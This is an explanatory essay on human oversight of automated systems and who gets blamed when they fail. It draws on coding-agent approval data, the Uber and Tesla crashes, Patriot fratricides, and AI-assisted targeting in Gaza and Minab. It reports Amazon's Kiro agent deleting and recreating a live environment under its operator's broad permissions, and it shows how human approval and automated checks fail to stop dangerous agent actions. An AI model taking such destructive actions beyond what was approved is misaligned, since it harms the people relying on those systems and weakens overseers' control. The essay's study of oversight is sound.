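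However, the interruption rate is weak evidence that users catch errors. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. An agent that runs without approval prompts may also take many more actions per turn, so interventions per action could have fallen even as interruptions rose. The technology news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

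An interruption also has to come in time. Medsker and Virmani warn on AIhub that autonomous systems act faster than people can intercept them. A late interruption matters little when the user can undo the action, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of almost a million, and the estimate relies on an AI model's classification of each action.

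One sensible policy is to let reversible work proceed and review everything else individually. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does roughly this. He runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. With four sessions open, he isn't watching any of them continuously, so he depends on noticing when one needs his attention.

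An agent can help human overseers by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An overseer would be most useful when the agent does not recognise its mistake, but the agent then has no reason to ask about it.

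On the public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person in some way, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Anthropic cites these patterns to argue that governments should not require a person to approve every action. Its experiment supports this more strongly than the usage data do, because if a rule had produced more prompts, people would probably have approved more of them without reading them.

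### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's errors when they review its finished work. They usually review it in a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone inspects before adding them to the project. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without further checks because people can review those edits later.

The amount of code to review is growing. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than others, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If reviewers spent the same total time on 25% more requests, they would have 20% less time for each. At the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, agents work overnight and leave finished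 pull requests for people to review in the morning.

Code is easier to check than most office work because a reviewer can run it. But in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, 36 people tested an agent's software and were about as confident when they missed the hidden defects as when they found them. Reviewing the code also can't undo other actions the agent took while writing it, such as deleting a database.

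### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage in a tool that customers use to track their costs. Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report from February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

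Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and the company said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

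The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the press coverage, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions. If so, the approval step failed because it did not apply, not because an approver clicked without reading.

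Amazon's explanation is partly convincing. An engineer with excessive permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. But calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence" assumes that people and agents with the same permissions are equally likely to use them that way, which may not be true. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing failures per change with and without an agent.

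The phrase "user error" fits Elish's pattern because it puts the fault on the operator and clears the technology. Amazon had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it both makes Kiro and employs the engineer. But its remedy was to require peer review for access to live systems, which implies that the fault lay partly in how it had granted permissions. None of these accounts names the engineer or reports any punishment, so the case shows more about how Amazon protected its product than about harm to an operator. The Financial Times' later article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, which would move some responsibility to management.

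### Answering for a decision someone else made

Contracts can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service for coding agents and found that they treat the agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent and make users responsible for the output, however much the agent did on its own. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in legal liability for agents' actions, especially for the companies that develop the models.

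People can also have to answer for a system's everyday decisions, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers. The six doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. The five finance workers had to explain loan approvals and rejections to customers, although software made those decisions and they had no power to do so. One said of rejected applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

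Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The bankers often could not see why the software had refused someone, and had few ways to add relevant circumstances that it had not taken into account, such as a bankruptcy caused by a natural disaster. One banker said he could only apologise when two friends in very similar situations received opposite decisions.

The remaining five workers, from recruitment, marketing, supply planning and a chain store, used software that made one course of action the default. A recruiting director had formal authority to depart from the software's recommendation, but said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". Disagreeing therefore took effort that agreeing did not. Rejecting a command at a permission prompt similarly takes extra effort, because the user has to work out what to do instead.

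Lee and colleagues chose these workplaces for their contrasts, so the 16 interviews can't show how common each arrangement is. Each arrangement also came from a different kind of work, so the effect of the software's role is hard to separate from that of the industry. The systems mostly scored, scheduled or recommended, and were not agents that run commands. The study documents who has to explain a decision but doesn't cover who gets punished for a bad one.

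SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. The researchers also found that companies expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. Workers who no longer learned anything from the people affected by the decisions often felt pressured to go along with the system.

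The same article reports on a framework in the journal *Digital Society* called the "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow. If one model drafts a plan, another retrieves the data and a third program acts, a person who approves the last step may know little about the first two. This resembles the problem of many hands, but some of the contributors are now software. The framework is a conceptual account of how responsibility could be lost, and it doesn't measure how often this happens.

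Companies often respond by naming someone as accountable. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published advice to "Name a human accountable for every decision", govern the whole system, and share responsibility among its developers and users. A company can name someone quickly, but to govern the whole system and share responsibility, it must settle what each developer and user can change.

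### When a safety case relies on approval

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the safety case for a powerful agent counts human approval as a safeguard against severe harm, such as the destruction of critical data, the value of that safeguard depends on the approver's hit rate, the share of dangerous actions the approver rejects. At the testers' hit rate of 13.6%, approval would prevent about a seventh of the dangerous actions that reached the approver. The share of actions with a human in the loop doesn't measure the hit rate.

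Adding a person to an automated check may help less than their separate hit rates suggest. Auto mode allowed 116 of the planted commands. The testers rejected only 6 of these, but would have rejected about 16 if they had been as likely to catch them as the other planted commands. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the planted commands, barely more than the 89.0% that auto mode stopped alone. Assuming in a safety case that the two checks are independent would overstate the protection.

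In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Approval is more useful for discovering that an agent repeatedly attempts dangerous actions than for preventing a single disaster. If an approver has a 13.6% chance of catching each attempt, she has about a 52% chance of catching at least one of five, assuming the attempts are independent. One catch could lead the developer to withdraw the agent, but that is little help if the first action to get through does irreversible damage.

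Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with its experiment, because a specialist who examines three important changes in a day has a very different job from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. But the 13.6% figure is little evidence of how well that specialist would do. Anyone making a safety case that relies on her would need to plant errors in the changes she reviews and count how many she finds.

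## Road crashes and the courts

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. The car recorded its sensor data and a video of Vasquez, so investigators could reconstruct what she and the software each did.

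### The last six seconds

This timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away |
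| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated the object as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It still treated the object as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicted that the object would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | The prediction changed with each classification |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It treated the bicycle as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
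| 1.5 | Unknown object | It planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | It registered an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

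Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber had also limited automatic braking to roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If braking within that limit could no longer prevent a crash, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

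The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down considerably. By December 2018 Uber had resolved the conflict and was testing with Volvo's system switched on.

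### The phone and the empty seat

Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. But while the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

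She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet she used to report problems with the car. The tablet's records showed no alerts and no input from her at the time. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the streaming service Hulu told police that her phone had been playing the talent show *The Voice*. The camera did not show the phone's screen, but the streaming records and the direction of her gaze strongly suggest that she was watching it.

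Uber prohibited phone use, and Vasquez knew the rule, but the company had made it easier to break. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars, and told Wired that cost had not been a factor.

Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, broke the phone rule on his first day alone in a car. He reported himself for taking a photo at a red light, and managers then showed him a video in which he kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster warning operators not to use their phones, also took a photo while working. Uber fired both men, and both told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car. Their accounts were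 self-interested, but the NTSB also concluded that removing the second operator had removed a safeguard and increased the remaining operator's workload.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for safety. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, urged executives by email to put a second operator back in every car.

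Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and on the night of the crash the car had asked her to take over only once. The NTSB noted that rare failures are harder for a human monitor to catch. Google had seen people stop paying attention in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes. They were supposed to watch the road, but some typed on their phones or fell asleep, and Google stopped the experiment within weeks.

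The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice, and state officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

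In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB explained why an operator in this job would inevitably lose vigilance, then named the operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, since a lapse can be predictable and still cause a crash. The NTSB also says it does not assign blame, but a reader who sees only the phrase "probable cause" could easily think it had blamed Vasquez.

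### One person charged

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The public argument over who was at fault lasted longer. Early coverage criticised Arizona's permissive rules, and Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. About three months after the crash, police released the streaming records and called the collision "entirely avoidable", and press attention shifted to Vasquez. This case also doesn't fit Elish's suggestion that a moral crumple zone forms immediately after an accident.

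The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked another county to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so she may have thought either that the company had done nothing criminal or that a crime would be too hard to prove. She sent the question of other charges back to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of the video, which she thought probably did not show accurately what a person in the driver's seat could have seen.

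Prosecutors charged Vasquez in September 2020 with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023), the conviction would count as a misdemeanour only if she completed her sentence. BusinessLIVE (2023) quotes the county attorney as saying that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets". The county attorney thus treated her much as aviation law treats a pilot in command, although software had been driving for the 19 minutes before the crash.

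### Was Vasquez in a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez had real control over this crash, and it is fair to blame her for not using it. She had the training and authority to take over, a working brake pedal and enough time to use it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation, but she would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road. Unlike the Three Mile Island operators, she was not misled by her instruments. Even Beltran, whom Uber had fired for using his phone, told Wired that what she did was far worse than his own lapse.

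The case for calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone rests on how Uber used her. The company built a car that would not brake hard in some emergencies, switched off the Volvo system that might have, and relied on one person to make up for both. It already knew that operators in that role looked at their phones. Three days after the crash, Uber representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had detected Herzberg but that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. Wired also reports that a technical program manager called the police, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that this would hide the company's disregard for risk.

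Vasquez is more blameworthy for watching a television show than an operator whose mind wandered, but that does not reduce Uber's blame. She was therefore at most a partial moral crumple zone. Probation for endangerment may be a fair response to her carelessness, but prosecutors charged only her, even though others had made the system depend so heavily on her attention.

It is less clear whether Vasquez's presence protected Uber. A month after prosecutors announced that they would not charge the company, its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment that valued it at $7.25 billion. But Uber had stopped road tests for nine months, lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off nearly 300 workers in Tempe. It postponed its planned driverless taxi service from 2018 to 2022. If her presence shielded the company, it was mainly from criminal liability, and Polk's letter does not show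 whether prosecutors would have charged Uber without her.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In one Florida case, the jury could divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car was using Autopilot, which can steer and adjust speed but needs constant supervision. It went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered lasting injuries. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who continued their case against Tesla.

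Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the system should have intervened and that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. They also told the jury about past statements on autonomous driving by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. According to Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, Tesla later argued that the judge should not have let the jury hear about those statements.

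Marketing affects how far a driver's inattention counts as his own doing. If a company leads customers to believe that a car can handle more than it can, some of them will predictably look away, and the company has helped to cause it. Driver monitoring matters for a similar reason, because a manufacturer that expects people to look away can design the car to detect this and warn them. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to do so, which gave carmakers notice of the problem before McGee's crash.

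On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. AP's *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jurors held Tesla significantly responsible because its technology had failed. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence law firm, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

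Tesla received only a third of the fault but a very large bill:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for both victims | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of it | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | About $243 million |

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault does not reduce them.

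In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after several of Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July.

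The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would create a duty to add features that are not standard in cars. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury found McGee mainly responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million if it counts only Tesla's share.

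The verdict shows that a careless driver does not always absorb all the blame. McGee's mistake was at least as obvious as Vasquez's, and Tesla was free to tell the jury about it. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, a much wider gap than in most vignette experiments on shared control, but the drivers in those vignettes were not reaching for a phone. A reversal on appeal could remove the verdict's legal force but would not change how these jurors reacted to the evidence.

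The two cases do not show that juries treat manufacturers more harshly than prosecutors do, because the courts had different questions to decide. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence and does not assign her a percentage of the fault. No jury compared Vasquez's fault with Uber's, because she pleaded guilty and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez and McGee were also in different positions. Vasquez was a trained employee with an explicit rule against using her phone, so it is reasonable to expect more of her than of a customer. But Uber had far more control over her working conditions than Tesla had over McGee's driving.

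### From two people in a car to none

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car and limited speeds to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. These changes to the job suggest that the company no longer regarded inattention as only the operator's problem.

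State rules varied widely. Pennsylvania's voluntary guidelines called for a second operator or extra training in tests above 25 mph. As of the NTSB's 2019 report, Arizona had no special safety requirements for test cars with an operator inside. It also allowed tests with nobody in the car if the company declared in writing that the vehicle met certain conditions, such as being able to bring itself to a safe state after a failure, but the state did not verify these declarations.

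A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat may still have a remote overseer, who either watches the car continuously and can take control or helps only when the car signals for help. An overseer who waits for a signal could not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the software gave no alert until a fifth of a second before impact. She might still help a car that has stopped at a blocked road, where a delay does little harm. If she is responsible for several cars, she also has less attention for each. In a sudden collision, her control could be nominal even if she were paying full attention.

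Vasquez and McGee each had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so their cases are poor guides to whether a remote assistant would be liable for a crash. A court would first have to establish what the assistant could see and whether the assistant could have stopped the car. Legislators can settle part of the question in advance, as the UK has tried to do with its Automated Vehicles Act.

### The cases that never reach a verdict

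Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a much worse crash, but minor crashes like this seldom lead to a public ruling on who was responsible.

Settlements keep other claims from reaching a verdict. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury heard their claims against the company, and McGee's settlement left Tesla as the only defendant at trial. The effect on the record is hard to predict. Companies may settle the cases they expect to lose, which would make verdicts look too favourable to them. But injured people also have a reason to sue whoever can pay, so the cases that reach trial may involve manufacturers more often than individual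 overseers.

One verdict shows that juries do not always let a driver's mistake excuse the manufacturer, and one prosecution shows that an overseer can face criminal charges when her employer does not. Two cases cannot establish how often either outcome occurs. Estimating that would require a sample drawn from all crashes involving automated cars, including those that ended in a private settlement or a dropped claim, with a record of who paid, who lost their job and who faced charges.

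## Military targeting and nuclear command

The crew of a Patriot battery has a job much like a safety driver's, with long quiet stretches and very little time to act. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, when the system fires unless she stops it. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

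### The Patriot shootings

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent the signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

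A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found many contributory factors. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

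The crew could probably have saved the Tornado by waiting, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. They had authority, a working control and a minute to use it, but almost no information that contradicted the screen. Waiting would also have been risky, since a real missile might have killed them. US investigators found no negligence by the crew, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline.

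After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard made an order to get ready equivalent to an order to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

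This time the operators got more of the blame. A *Washington Post* report from December 2004, reposted by the AI Incident Database, says a military investigation traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

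The tactical director comes closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than the Tornado crew does, although his ambiguous order helped cause the shooting. The technology also drew criticism in both cases. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, but said that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With that many flights, a system that mistook only one in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones.

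The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that requiring control on paper achieves much. For roughly 20 years, he writes, the rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and developers and users thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training and that similar mistakes still happened in tests.

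Real human control also made missile defence harder. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles.

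### Twenty seconds for a target

A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile may be about to hit them. An intelligence officer who approves names on a target list usually faces no such physical limit, so the time she gets depends much more on her organisation.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. They said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. From then on, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said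 he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that attacking it would comply with international law and the army's own restrictions.

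This reply mostly describes what analysts had to do, while the officers described actual practice, so both could be partly true. But six anonymous officers may not know how other units worked. Records of how long analysts kept each file open, like the Cigna spreadsheet, would be much better evidence.

If the officers' account is right, the check had little chance of catching the most likely errors. Confirming that a target is male would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours of work.

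### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, while a UN mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Several reports say that about 120 of the dead were children.

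It is also well established that US forces used the Maven Smart System in this war. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and helps people plan strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. How it contributed to the strike on the school is much less certain.

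The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the results by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked in March whether AI had played a role. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from unnamed officials.

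These officials broadly agree that the information about the target was out of date. The United States had classified the building as part of a naval facility, and it had since become a school. The accounts differ over who could have noticed:

- The Decoder summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not share information.
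- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, although public information and newer satellite images showed a school.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that the targeting software itself contained these alerts.
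- Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators considered overuse of Maven a contributing factor, alongside bad intelligence and outdated images. A French account of this, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, has a headline that makes Palantir's AI the origin of the strike, which is a stronger claim than the one it attributes to the investigators.

Whether the person who approved the strike had only nominal control depends on which of these accounts is right. If nobody could see the 2019 note, she might have studied the file for an hour without finding the mistake, unless she asked for new images. If an alert was on the screen, someone had a real chance to prevent the strike, and the question is who decided to ignore the alert. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right,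 but that person could still have depended entirely on a file that was wrong.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That claim is hard to assess while the Pentagon withholds its findings. It could also be true even if Maven displayed a wrong record, because the software could have been working as designed. This is one of the conditions under which Elish expects operators to take the blame.

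Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to a June 2026 report in The Next Web. News reports conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that it apparently played no decisive role in choosing them. Amodei's answer suggests that a company can supply part of a targeting system without learning afterwards what its product did.

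According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures don't resolve the question either, because software that recognised every building correctly could still rely on an old record of what a building was used for.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A second automated check could help if it compares targets with recent satellite images, but it would probably repeat the first system's mistakes if it used the same database.

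As of July, the US government had not directly accepted blame for the Minab strike, and the press accounts do not identify any operator as the culprit. So far, the case looks more like what Dan Davies calls an accountability sink than a moral crumple zone.

### Why criminal intent is hard to prove

According to EconoTimes, the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Convicting an individual would require proving much more. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the treaty, but its definition illustrates what prosecutors generally have to prove.

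The statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge. If an officer approves a strike because her screen shows a naval facility, she intends to hit a naval facility. She may have been careless to trust the screen, but that does not satisfy the requirement of intent.

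Automation bias makes such a mistake more likely and the defence more believable. If the system has usually been right, a court can easily accept that the officer trusted it. The system's log may be her best evidence, because it shows that she received a recommendation to attack a military target.

Some courts have accepted a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and still spent only 20 seconds on each, might meet that standard. She could reply that she believed each target was probably genuine, and at 90% accuracy she would have been right. The recklessness is easier to see in the decision to approve thousands of targets this way than in any one approval.

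Responsibility might then fall on her commanders, but they have a defence too. The Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. This rule generally applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so the operator's honest mistake can also protect her commanders. Prosecutors would then need evidence of the commanders' own intent.

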